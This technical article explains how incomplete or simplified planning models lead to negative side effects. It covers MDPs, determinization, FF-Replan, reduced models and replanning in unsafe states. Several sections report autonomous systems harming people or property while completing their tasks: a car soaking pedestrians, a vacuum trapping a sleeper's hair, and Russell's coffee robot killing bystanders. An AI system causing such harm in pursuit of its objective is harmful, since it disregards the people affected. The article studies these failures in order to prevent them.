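# Negative side effects caused by incomplete or simplified planning models

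## Planning models and what they leave out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses computation to choose a course of action. A planning program, or planner, uses a model that describes the situations that can arise, the actions available in them and what each action leads to. The planner searches the model for the course of action that scores best, and a robot or vehicle then carries it out in the real world. Every model leaves things out, sometimes because its designers did not know about them and sometimes because they dropped them so that the computer could finish the search in time. As a result, an action that scores well in the model can cause harm that the model does not include, which researchers call a negative side effect.

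Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, illustrate the problem with a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers position and time but omits the fact that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. The robot therefore takes the fastest route, which crosses a rug, and delivers the box on time but dirties the rug, although no part of the robot malfunctions.

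### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical form for such a model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, show that most of the models used in AI planning are special cases of it. An MDP has four parts:

- a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment (where the robot stands, whether it is pushing the box);
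- a set of actions (move or push in one of four directions);
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- rewards or costs for states and actions (here, one unit of time per step).

The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one, so the history adds nothing. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. In the box robot's model, position and action are enough to predict the next position, so the model satisfies the assumption and can be exactly right about everything it covers. A test that compares predicted with actual arrival times would find no error.

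A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the value of a policy is the total reward, or total cost, to expect from following it. Where the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, planners speak of a stochastic shortest path problem. The lowest expected cost from a state s, written V(s), is zero at the goal and everywhere else satisfies

V(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ],

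where C(s, a) is the cost of the action and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words: pay for one step, then add the average cost of carrying on as well as possible from wherever that step leads. Suppose that a push moves the box one cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. One cell from the goal, V = 1 + 0.1 · V, which gives V = 1.11 steps. Ten cells away in a straight line the figure is 11.1. The planner compares routes by numbers of this kind, and the rug does not enter into any of them.

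Some tasks, such as delivering mail in an office year after year, have no final goal that ends them. Their total reward can grow without limit, in which case every policy that earns any reward looks equally good. Planners commonly handle this with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.95, the value Saisubramanian and colleagues used in their experiments, a reward twenty steps ahead counts for about 36% of an immediate one. Boutilier and colleagues interpret discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step, for example because a robot breaks down. Discounting also shrinks later penalties, so a harm that appears long after the action that caused it has little weight even in a model that includes it.

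Designers usually describe states by features rather than listing them one by one. Features are variables such as the robot's row, its column and whether it is pushing the box, and each combination of their values is one state (a "factored" state). On a grid of 15 by 15 cells, these three features give 450 states. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that number. Ten more, for things like a wet floor, an open door or a person nearby, bring it to 460,800, and the full table of transition probabilities for a single action grows from about 200,000 entries to about 212 billion. Planners can store such tables compactly, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of features, which gives designers a reason to leave features out.

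### What counts as a negative side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues define a negative side effect as an event that occurs with probability N(ζ, E) when an agent follows a trajectory ζ in an environment E. A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). For the box robot, N is 1 for any trajectory that pushes the box over the rug and 0 for all others. If the rug is removed, N is 0 for those same trajectories.

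N therefore takes the environment as an argument, so a designer who has tested the robot in bare rooms has learned nothing about N's value in furnished ones. N is also not part of the agent's MDP. The definition assumes that N exists but does not require the agent to have access to it.

A separate penalty represents how bad the event is. It depends on the trajectory, the environment and a parameter for the user's tolerance, which two owners of the same rug may set differently. The definition works less well when the person harmed is not the user, because a tolerance set by a car's owner does not measure how much the car's behavior harms a pedestrian. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, meaning harms to others, and notes that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. *Be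 Considerate* (2021) adds that an effect that is positive for one agent may be negative for another.

Under the same definition, a side effect is Markovian if it appears immediately after a single action in a single state, as dirt on a rug does. It is avoidable if some policy completes the task with N equal to 0 on every trajectory that policy can produce. The dirt is avoidable if there is clear floor around the rug, but not if the rug covers the whole room. In that case, somebody has to decide whether moving the box is worth dirtying the rug.

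### Why models are incomplete

Planning models are incomplete partly because nobody can write down everything an action requires or everything it does. Philosophers and AI researchers have long used the term "qualification problem" for the first difficulty, that the list of facts that must hold for an action to work has no natural end. Pushing a box succeeds if the floor is level, the box is not glued down, nothing is behind it, and so on. The second difficulty, called the ramification problem, is that the list of an action's effects has no natural end either. Pushing a box moves it, but may also dirty a rug, scratch a wall, wake somebody up or block a door. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a vase standing in a robot's path. A designer who worries about the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a room contains many other things the robot could damage, and it may not be feasible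 to identify them all and penalize damage to each.

Another reason is that designers test a system in one place and users run it in another. NuTonomy tested its self-driving taxis in Singapore before bringing them to Boston, where they encountered flocks of seagulls standing in the road. The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks* describes the birds as a local obstacle the cars had not come across in Singapore.

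On January 3, 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a 52-year-old woman asleep on her floor in Changwon, South Korea. According to The Daily Telegraph's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), she could not free herself and called the fire department, and two paramedics worked her hair out of the nozzle, though she lost several strands. Sitting and sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, so testing a vacuum cleaner only in homes with beds would not have revealed the problem. In the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) cite the incident as one that emerged only after deployment in Asia. They call the machine a Roomba, apparently in error. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, also called it a Roomba at first, but then added a statement from Roomba's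 maker, iRobot, that the vacuum was not one of its models.

Limited computing time also leads designers to simplify models. Because of the arithmetic of features above, a planner with a fuller model may not produce an answer in time for it to be useful. Designers respond by removing features or by using a reduced model, which keeps only some of the possible outcomes of each action.

### Omissions made knowingly and omissions nobody noticed

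Omissions made to save computing time differ from those with the other two causes because a fuller model exists, at least on paper. The designer can solve small instances with both models and compare the results, work out how much task reward the simpler model loses, and restore the omitted feature. Boutilier and colleagues write that analysts in operations research ordinarily build models by hand and ignore features that seem irrelevant. They doubt that AI planning can rely on this approach, since its users often lack an analyst's expertise.

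When nobody noticed the omission, there is no fuller model to compare with, so guarantees that depend on that comparison are of no use, however strong they are. The designer of the box robot cannot calculate the harm from ignoring the rug, because the calculation would need the missing fact. That information has to come from outside the model, usually from a person who sees the rug after the robot has been over it.

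Deliberate and unnoticed omissions are not always easy to separate. A designer can knowingly remove a feature without realizing that any harm depends on it. For example, a designer might leave out the flooring plan because it has no bearing on travel time, without ever thinking about dirt. An unnoticed omission can also become a known one as reports come in. In 2016 a father in Arkansas posted on Facebook that his Roomba had run into dog mess and spread it through the house (the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues places what appears to be the same case in Florida). The Ringer (2016) quotes an iRobot spokesperson as saying "we see this a lot". By then the company could hardly call the gap unnoticed in the vacuums it went on selling without a remedy. iRobot did eventually close the gap. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reports that the company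 built a database of pet waste, with the help of many thousands of Play-Doh models, and trained a later Roomba to recognize it.

The Ringer concluded in 2016 that the design had not failed. The vacuum "worked as advertised", and the dog was to blame. The vacuum did work as advertised, as did the systems in most of the cases here. It was removing dirt from the floor, perhaps in the best way its information allowed. A negative side effect can occur without a malfunction, so a check for malfunctions tends to miss it.

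### Effects not predicted and effects not priced

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between effects that a model fails to predict, because no state feature or transition represents them, and effects that it predicts correctly but does not penalize. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that scratches a wall. The robot may well observe the scratch, but it will not try to avoid scratches if nothing marks them as undesirable.

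Their 2022 experiments include both versions of the box and rug problem. In the main version, the state has four features: the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. These features distinguish pushing the box over the rug from pushing it over bare floor, but the planner treats the two the same because the only cost is time. Fixing this takes one more cost term, which could be added by a designer or learned as a penalty after deployment.

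In the other version, the researchers removed the surface type, which is irrelevant to the task, and trained the penalty only on whether the robot is pushing the box. The penalty then helps little or not at all. The harm depends on the surface, which the penalty can't take into account, so the same recorded situation draws a complaint on one occasion and none on the next. At best, the robot could learn that pushing boxes is somewhat bad on average, which doesn't help because its task requires pushing a box.

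Their other running example is a driverless car carefully designed to yield to pedestrians and obey traffic rules, which drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks somebody on the pavement. Driving fast through puddles is optimal if the objective is to minimize travel time. The simulated version penalizes a high-speed move by one unit and a low-speed move by two, and its state records puddles and nearby pedestrians. The designers could therefore penalize splashing using features already in the model. The researchers also ran a version without puddles and pedestrians in the state, where the designers could not do this.

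The hair case fits neither description neatly. The cleaner detected something on the floor and treated it as dust because it could not distinguish hair from dust. A penalty for swallowing hair would not have helped, because the cleaner could not tell when to apply it.

### A fault of the model or of the objective?

Researchers disagree about what causes negative side effects. Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where the design went wrong, and they attribute negative side effects to wrong objectives. They argue that a designer who writes an objective about one aspect of a large environment, such as getting a box to the other side of a room, expresses indifference to every other aspect. An agent that optimizes this objective may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. They add that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data",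 so better prediction alone would not prevent it. The designer should have written something closer to "do the task, subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, also treats side effects as a specification problem. The agent receives one reward function, and the experimenters judge it by another that it never observes. *Be Considerate* likewise traces side effects to underspecified objectives, and repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is sent out for coffee and kills the people in the coffee shop who are in its way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) attributes the problem to designers leaving features out of the objective that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter. The same description would fit an incomplete planning model just as well.

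Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar accept that misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects, but argue that a side effect doesn't prove misalignment. Their example is a group of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls and didn't start again. The cars' objective of avoiding obstacles was exactly what their users wanted, but they lacked the information that edging forward can startle birds into leaving. Quartz's *Seagulls*, citing Bloomberg, reports that nuTonomy's engineers solved the problem by programming the cars to creep forward slightly. This fix accounted for the effect of moving forward on the birds without changing the cars' objective. Perception also contributed to the problem. nuTonomy's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, told the Boston Globe, in a remark reprinted in Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars*, that the car could ignore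 a single bird as too small to matter, but a flock looked like one big object, so the company had to train the car to recognize birds.

The gull example shows that a sound objective combined with a poor model can produce unwanted behavior, but it is weaker as a counterexample to Amodei and colleagues. The 2016 paper has a separate category for agents that have the correct objective but go wrong because of bad training data or "an insufficiently expressive model", and the gull example fits there. It is also not a typical side effect, because the car fails at its own task, whereas the damage in the rug, puddle and dog mess examples occurs while the agent succeeds at its task. The survey's classification includes side effects that prevent the agent from finishing its task, but the 2022 paper excludes them.

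Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In an MDP, the reward function is a component of the model, so "the model was incomplete" can mean that a cost is missing or that a prediction is. The rest can be settled with the box robot, which shows that either gap is enough to cause the harm. If the robot has a perfect simulation of the room, including dirt, but its objective is only to minimize time, it still crosses the rug. If its objective weighs a clean rug heavily but its model leaves out surfaces, it predicts no dirt on any route and again crosses the rug. A designer who closes only one gap may therefore see no change in behavior and may wrongly conclude that the repair was pointless.

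The two gaps also tend to occur together, because designers choose state features based on what the task requires, and the objective defines the task. If the objective omits the rug, surface type seems irrelevant, and an engineer short of computing time has good reason to remove it from the model.

Missing features also affect the remedies that Amodei and colleagues propose, most of which modify the objective. One is an impact penalty, which penalizes the agent according to the distance between the state it brings about and the state that would have followed had it done nothing. The designer then doesn't have to list every object the agent should leave undisturbed, but the distance reflects only the features included in the state. Amodei and colleagues concede that the result may be very sensitive to the choice of representation, since a spinning fan could be represented as an unchanging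 part of the room or as something in constant change. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise the same objection in their survey, noting that such methods assume a state representation rich enough to register the deviation. If a robot's state consists only of its own position and that of the box, dirtying a rug doesn't change the state and so adds nothing to the penalty.

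## Planning while ignoring some outcomes of actions

A designer can shrink an MDP by deleting some of the possible outcomes of actions. The box robot needs 11.1 steps on average to cover ten cells, because one push in ten fails. If the designer deletes the failures, the model predicts that the same trip takes 10 steps. This estimate is about a tenth too low for every route, so the planner still picks the right one. When a push fails in the real room, the robot pushes again.

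Suppose a failed push makes the box slip sideways, and a glass vase stands beside one of two equally long routes. If the planning model leaves out the slip, the routes look identical and the planner may take either. A heavy penalty for breaking the vase would not help, because no push in that model sends the box into it.

The most extreme reduced model is a determinization, in which every action has exactly one outcome. Planning with a determinization is faster because classical planners, which solve deterministic problems, search only the states that seem to lie on the way to the goal, while planners for MDPs have typically computed values or policies for the whole state space.

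### FF-Replan

Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, gave the first technical description of the program that made determinization popular. It works as follows:

1. Convert the problem into a deterministic one, discarding all probabilities.
2. Run FF, a fast classical planner, to find a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal.
3. Follow that sequence through the deterministic model and store, for each state along it, the action to take there.
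4. Execute the stored action for the current state and observe the state that results.
5. If the table holds an action for the new state, carry on. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 and plan from there.

FF-Replan responds to an unexpected state only after reaching it. If a box fails to move, FF-Replan doesn't treat this as unexpected, because its table of planned actions already has one for that state.

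The 2004 International Planning Competition was the first to include a probabilistic track. Younes, Littman and colleagues designed its problem language and tests. A server simulated each problem, sending the planner a state and receiving an action. Each planner had 15 minutes to run 30 trials of a problem, and its score depended on how many trials reached the goal and how many actions the successful ones took. FF-Replan won against a field of mostly MDP solvers. It did not enter in 2006, but when Yoon and colleagues ran a later version on that year's problems, it reached the goal in an average of 77% of trials across the nine problem types, compared with 54% for the official winner.

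A program that ignored probabilities had beaten programs built to reason about them, which led some researchers to suggest that replanning might be all that probabilistic planning needs. Yoon and colleagues disagreed. They credited the speed of classical planners, but also wrote that most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. On the 14 problems from 2004 about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, the winning version succeeded in all 30 trials on 12, and it failed on the other two apparently because FF, the classical planner it used, took too long. The worst that can happen in those problems is that a block falls on the table or a truck drives to the wrong city, and the planner can then replan and lose only a few steps.

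### Keeping the likeliest outcome or keeping them all

The 2004 winner used single-outcome determinization, which keeps the most probable outcome of each action and deletes the rest. Yoon and colleagues later switched to all-outcomes determinization, which turns every possible outcome into a separate action. For example, a push that may move the box or make it slip becomes two actions, "push and move" and "push and slip", each with a guaranteed outcome. The robot performs the same push whichever one the planner selects.

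The versions differ on the 2004 problems where mistakes were harder to recover from than in block stacking. Each number is the count of trials, out of 30, that reached the goal.

| Problem | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that may explode when put down | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Two roads, only one with spare tires | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky double move | 0 | 11 | 17 |
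| Air travel with steps that usually fail | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the air travel problem, each action takes effect only after a further "complete" action, which has a small chance of success. Single-outcome determinization keeps only the most likely outcome of "complete", in which nothing happens, so no traveler in the model can reach a destination and FF finds no plan. The all-outcomes version includes the successful outcome as a separate action, so it follows the sensible policy of trying "complete" until it succeeds.

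All-outcomes determinization selects an action only if that action begins some sequence with a nonzero chance of reaching the goal, so the program stops acting once no such sequence exists. But it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance the same as a certainty, because it plans as if it could choose the outcome of each action.

The model now includes the slip again, so a penalty for broken glass can apply to it. But the planner avoids the penalty by always selecting "push and move" instead of "push and slip". The robot follows the same route past the same vase, with the same 10% risk as before. A reduced model can therefore include the harmful outcome and penalize it correctly without changing the planner's behavior.

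### Problems in which ignoring chance is costly

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to characterize the problems on which a replanner loses to a planner that takes account of probabilities. They called these problems "probabilistically interesting". The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions informally:

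- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths part, the agent's choice of action affects which one it ends up on.
- Somewhere on the way is a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach, and the agent can make it less likely by choosing one action over another when both could still lead to the goal.

In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. People nearby are certain to put the ladder back if asked. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats climbing as always safe, so it climbs. An all-outcomes planner that looks for the shortest plan also climbs, because it can select the outcome "climb and land safely".

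A third determinization leads to the right choice. It keeps every outcome as a separate action but assigns a cost of −ln p to an outcome of probability p. Landing safely then has a cost of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, while calling for help is certain to work and has a cost of 0. Because adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, the plan with the lowest total cost is the single most probable path to the goal. The planner can still choose the wrong action when an action may succeed in several ways. Suppose one action reaches the goal by either of two paths, each with probability 0.45, and another reaches it by one path with probability 0.6. The first works 90% of the time, but the planner chooses the second because its path has a cost of 0.51, compared with 0.80 for each path of the first.

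The conditions all concern whether the agent reaches its goal, and most negative side effects do not prevent that. Ordinary block stacking has no dead ends, so it is not probabilistically interesting, and replanners do very well on it. If the blocks were made of glass, a replanner would reach the goal just as often, but it would leave broken glass on the floor.

Something similar happened in the competition. In the 2004 version of exploding blocks, a destroyed table was a dead end. In the 2006 version, it no longer led to one immediately, and the scoring still counted only goals reached and actions taken. A trial in which the planner blew up the table and then finished its tower therefore counted the same as one in which the table survived. The all-outcomes FF-Replan reached the goal in 52% of the 2006 trials, the joint best result. Yoon and colleagues looked into the improvement and found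 that considering the explosion was not nearly as important in the new problems, which is true for building the towers but not for preserving the tables.

### Hindsight optimization

A planner that considers only one future, in which everything goes well, has no basis for avoiding a dead end. With hindsight optimization, it considers many possible futures. Researchers had already used the method to control congestion in computer networks, and Yoon and colleagues proposed combining it with FF to address their own program's weakness.

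Before each decision, the program draws a random number for each of the next h steps. The number for step i determines the outcome of whatever action the agent takes at that step. If the box slips one time in ten, a number above 0.9 could mean that a push at that step slips. Fixing the numbers makes the problem deterministic, so a classical planner can solve it, although the same push may work at step 3 and slip at step 4. The program then draws new numbers, solves the problem again and repeats this many times. Unlike all-outcomes determinization, this method doesn't let the planner pick a favorable outcome, because the random numbers make about a tenth of the sampled pushes slip.

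The action chosen depends heavily on how the program combines the plans for the sampled futures. Yoon and colleagues suggested recording the first action of each plan and taking the most frequent one. In the roof example, this would lead the planner to climb, because climbing works and is the quickest way down in 60% of the futures. The planner could instead average the value of each action over all the futures. It would then call for help, because the average for climbing would include a fatal fall in 40% of them. FF-Hindsight, a planner that Yoon and other researchers published in 2008, estimates values from sampled futures this way.

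Averaging is also biased, because the planner makes each plan with the random outcomes given in advance. For example, a corridor might end in two doors, each with an independent 50% chance of setting off an alarm. At least one door is silent in three futures out of four, and a planner given the outcomes in advance will always choose a silent door when there is one. The corridor therefore appears to offer a 75% chance of silence, but a real robot at the doors has only a 50% chance. The planner would choose the corridor over a route with a 70% chance of silence, even though that route is better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the average underestimates the true distance to the goal.

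The method also takes more computing time, since the program has to solve many planning problems for every state it encounters. A related method called policy rollout needs less computing time. It simulates taking each available action once, lets FF-Replan finish the task from the resulting state, and averages the results of several such runs. This adds one step of lookahead. In a prototype that Yoon and colleagues tried on the 2006 exploding blocks, it improved significantly on plain FF-Replan.

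### Primary and exceptional outcomes

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, keep the probabilities in the model and instead limit how much bad luck the planner has to consider. They divide the outcomes of each action into primary ones, which can occur any number of times in a plan, and exceptional ones, which can occur only a limited number of times. Two numbers define a family of models:

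- l is the largest number of primary outcomes that any action may have;
- k is the number of exceptions the planner prepares for on any one trajectory.

The 2004 version of FF-Replan corresponds to l = 1 and k = 0, with the most likely outcome as the primary one. Larger values of l and k bring the model closer to the full MDP. All-outcomes determinization falls outside the family because it splits one action into several.

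To keep track of exceptions, the reduced model attaches a counter j to each state s. The counter starts at k and records how many more exceptions the planner will take into account. If outcome i of an action has probability pᵢ in the full model and leads from s to s′, the new transition function T′ works like this:

- When j is above 0, every outcome keeps its true probability pᵢ. A primary outcome leads to (s′, j), and an exception leads to (s′, j − 1).
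- When j is 0, exceptions have probability 0. Each primary outcome has probability pᵢ divided by the sum of the primary outcomes' probabilities, so that the total is again 1.

Suppose a push moves the box with probability 0.85, makes it slip sideways with probability 0.10 and tips it over with probability 0.05. The designer classes moving and slipping as primary outcomes and tipping as exceptional, and sets k to 1. At first the planner uses all three probabilities. After the box has tipped over once, the planner treats a second tip as impossible and changes the probabilities to 0.895, 0.105 and 0.

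The counter multiplies the size of the full state space by k + 1. But some search algorithms, such as the LAO* algorithm used by Pineda and Zilberstein, examine only states the agent can reach from its starting point, and removing exceptions can greatly reduce the number of those states.

Raising k from 0 to 1 makes a large difference when the planner's full model includes a cost for the harm. At k = 0, the box never tips in the simplified model, so the planner ignores the cost of tipping. At k = 1, the planner counts the first tip at its true probability and ignores any others. On a trip of 20 pushes, the robot tips the box once on average, and the chance of at least one tip is 64%. A planner with k = 1 therefore counts about two thirds of the expected damage, which is often enough to make it choose a safer route if there is one.

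### The replanning loop and its exact cost

A plan from a reduced model can run out, because more than k exceptions may occur. Pineda and Zilberstein handle this with a loop that prepares the next plan before the agent needs it:

1. Solve the reduced model and start executing the plan, lowering the counter by one at each exception.
2. When the counter reaches 0, execute the action that the plan still provides for the current state, and compute a new plan in the meantime.
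3. Since nobody yet knows where that action will lead, start the new plan from an artificial state. A single free action leads from it to every state the agent might find itself in, exceptions included, with the probabilities of the full model.
4. When the action ends, switch to the new plan and set the counter back to k.

The loop assumes that the planner can finish a new plan in the time one action takes. Pineda and Zilberstein also offer a variant without this assumption. The planner improves its estimates until the agent needs an action, then uses the best action found so far. Deciding what a moving vehicle should do if no action is ready is a separate problem.

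Because the loop follows fixed rules, its designers can calculate its expected cost exactly instead of estimating it from simulations. The agent moves through pairs (s, j) as a Markov chain. While j is above 0, the chain follows T′. At j = 0, it follows the full model's transition function T, since any outcome can occur in reality, and the counter returns to k. The expected cost of this chain from the start to the goal is the agent's average cost when it plans with the reduced model and acts in the full one.

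An example from the same paper shows how much planned and actual costs can differ. Two actions each cost 1 to perform. Action A then leads to a further cost of 100 with probability 0.1 or 10 with probability 0.9, so its true expected cost is 20. Action B leads to a further cost of 95 or 5 with equal probability, so its true expected cost is 51. In a model that keeps only A's bad outcome and B's good one, A appears to cost 101 and B appears to cost 6. The planner therefore chooses B and incurs an average cost of 51.

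If the designer now restores A's good outcome, the planner's estimate for A falls to the correct 20, but its estimate for B stays too low at 6, so the choice doesn't change. It changes only after the designer restores B's bad outcome too. Someone who tests omitted outcomes one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. The benefit of adding outcomes is not submodular, so the standard guarantee for methods that build up a set one item at a time does not apply.

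The exact calculation needs the full model, which exists only when the omissions are deliberate. It also needs a plan for every state of the reduced model, and for k above 0, computing these plans takes longer than solving the original problem. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore use the calculation on small problems and apply what they learn to larger ones.

### The racetrack

The main test is a simulated race car on a grid. The car's state is its position and velocity in two dimensions. At each step the car can raise, lower or keep its speed in each dimension, which gives nine actions. Sometimes the car slips and its speed doesn't change at all, and sometimes the acceleration is wrong in one dimension. The aim is to reach the finish line in as few moves as possible.

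Pineda and Zilberstein compared the best possible determinization with the best possible model that has up to two primary outcomes per action, both with k = 0. The percentages are the extra cost over planning with the full model.

| Track | States | Best determinization | Best model with two primary outcomes | All-outcomes determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9.22% | 5.40% | 126.8% |
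| Medium | 2,219 | 28.18% | 7.42% | 118.6% |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.91% | 11.53% | 102.8% |

The loss from using even the best determinization rises steeply with the size of the track. Choosing different outcomes could not reduce it, because the comparison already includes every choice that treats symmetrical actions alike. Planning with two outcomes per action removes most of the loss. All-outcomes determinization more than doubles the number of moves because of the action meant to leave the speed unchanged. This action has a small chance of accelerating the car in each direction, and the planner can choose which of these outcomes occurs, so it may plan to drive the whole track without choosing to accelerate.

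A second experiment varied k on a track with 34,897 states and three different finishing points. Plans from the determinization, which used the most likely outcomes, had costs 19% to 35% above the optimum. Preparing for a single exception (k = 1) reduced this excess to below 4% for all three finishing points, and planning was between 54 and about 290 times faster than with the full model. With k = 3 the excess was about 1% or less, but for one finishing point planning took longer than with the full model. Adding a second primary outcome with k = 0 reduced the cost for two finishing points and slightly raised it for the third, so a more complete model does not always produce a better plan.

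These results are also the best argument for ignoring some outcomes, because slow planning can outweigh the benefit of a better plan. In an earlier racetrack experiment, *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) counted each second of planning as one action. On that measure, planning with k = 1 models did 12% to 24% better than using the same search algorithm on the full model.

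### The triangle tireworld

In the triangle tireworld, a problem devised by Little and Thiebaux, a car travels between locations on a triangular road map. Each time it arrives at a location, it may have a flat tire. Some locations have a spare, but at the others a flat strands the car, which is a dead end. The direct route to the goal has no spares, while a longer route has one at every stop.

A move has two possible outcomes, so there are two determinizations, one that assumes tires never go flat and one that assumes they always do. Pineda and Zilberstein tried both on ten problems of increasing size, with 50 trials of each. When the planner assumed that every move ends in a flat, the car reached the goal in all 50 trials on nine of the problems. On the largest problem it reached the goal in 28 trials, and the other 22 failed only because the planner ran out of time. When the planner assumed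 no flats, the car reached the goal in 30 trials on the smallest problem, 10 on the second, 4 on the third and none on the other seven.

The 2019 paper first gives 60% as the probability of a flat tire, then as the probability of not having one. The program code printed in the 2014 paper sets the probability of a flat at 40%, and the results fit that figure. The direct road has one stop before the goal in the smallest problem, three in the second and five in the third. With a 40% chance of a flat at each stop, the car should reach the goal in 60%, 22% and 8% of trials, and the observed shares were 60%, 20% and 8%. With a 60% chance of a flat, they should have been about 40%, 6% and 1%.

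The correction matters because it makes "no flat" the more likely outcome, so the usual rule of keeping the most likely outcome selects the determinization that strands the car. The successful plan comes from a model that predicts a flat on every move, which is wrong most of the time. That prediction forces the planner to keep to places with spares, so the car has one if a tire does go flat.

Always keeping the worst outcome does not work for every problem, though. Pineda and Zilberstein report that it would perform poorly on the racetrack and would leave every passenger at the airport in the air travel problem. All-outcomes determinization does not help in the tireworld either. Its success rate there fell quickly as the problems grew, because the planner can always select the outcome "arrive without a flat".

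### Choosing which outcomes to keep

Since no rule of thumb works everywhere, Pineda and Zilberstein have a program choose the determinization. It tries every determinization of a problem type on a small example, uses simulation to estimate how often each reaches the goal and at what cost, and keeps the one with the highest success rate, using cost to break ties. The planner then uses that determinization on larger problems of the same type.

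On versions of four problem types from the 2008 competition, the program chose models that a person might not have chosen. For the tireworld, it chose the model in which tires always go flat. For air travel, it assumed that every "complete" action succeeds, including one whose real chance of success is 1 in 25. For exploding blocks, it combined the two approaches, assuming that a block put on the table always explodes, although the real chance is 40%, and that a block put on another block never does. These assumptions steer the planner away from risking the table, which the rest of the tower depends on.

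For exploding blocks, however, the planner with the best determinization alone (k = 0) succeeded at all on only three of the ten problems. With k = 3, it reached the goal in 252 of 500 trials, while FF-Replan reached it in 187 using the most likely outcomes and 200 using all outcomes. Across all four problem types, the planner had 1,078 successes. This is about as many as in the published results for an improved FF-Hindsight, which had a longer time limit and at most 1,084 successes when scaled to the same number of trials.

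A second procedure, which the researchers used for the racetrack, starts with the full model and deletes outcomes one by one, each time choosing the deletion that leaves the lowest expected cost. This is a sensible way to protect performance on the task, but it can remove side effects that the full model doesn't penalize. For example, a push might sometimes knock over a vase and otherwise work normally. If the full model has no penalty for knocking over the vase, deleting that outcome doesn't raise the expected cost, so the procedure can delete it. The table in exploding blocks fared better only because the planner needed it.

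## Replanning in dangerous states

When an outcome missing from its model occurs, a replanner such as FF-Replan stops and computes a new plan. Lin (2015) points out in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that the usual account of planning during execution assumes an agent can do this without penalty. In most real settings, the world keeps changing while the agent plans. A drone has to work against gravity while its computer plans, and a Mars rover that plans for too long as a sandstorm approaches may be damaged before it acts.

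*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) treats replanning in a dangerous state as a negative side effect in its own right. It occurs when an outcome that the reduced model leaves out puts the agent in a state where stopping to replan is unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless car misses a turn and works out a new route in the middle of an intersection. The danger comes from the reduction, because with the full model the car would already have an action for every state it could reach and would never need to stop and plan.

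### The definition

Let T be the transition function of the full model, and let θ′(s, a) be the set of outcomes that a reduced model M′ keeps for action a in state s. A person decides which states are unsafe for replanning, and D(s′) is true for those states. The side effects of planning with M′ are then the set

NSE(M′) = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ is not in θ′(s, a) }.

A state belongs to the set if some action can actually lead there, the agent should not stop there, and the reduced model omits it from that action's outcomes.

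This definition is narrower than the one for the box robot and the rug because it covers only danger that comes from stopping and excludes damage the agent has already done. Suppose again that a push can slip and break a vase, and that the planning model omits the slip. The robot can stand beside the broken glass indefinitely, so D is false for that state and the broken vase does not count.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein classify the side effect as irreversible, fully observable and avoidable, with a severity that depends on the state. It is avoidable because the designer can always go back to the full model, though this makes planning slower.

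### A robot on the pavement

The main example is a robot traveling on a pavement beside a street. It has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 0.02 chance when it moves slowly. If these are chances per step, the risk of at least one slide over ten steps is 65% at the fast pace (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 18% at the slow pace (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In a model that omits sliding, both risks are zero. If a slow step covers the same distance but takes twice as long, the planner compares 10 units of time with 20 and chooses the fast pace.

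NSE(M′) contains the street at either pace, because membership depends only on whether a slide is possible. A designer who checks whether the set is empty will find the danger, but won't learn whether the chance of a slide is 65% or 18%.

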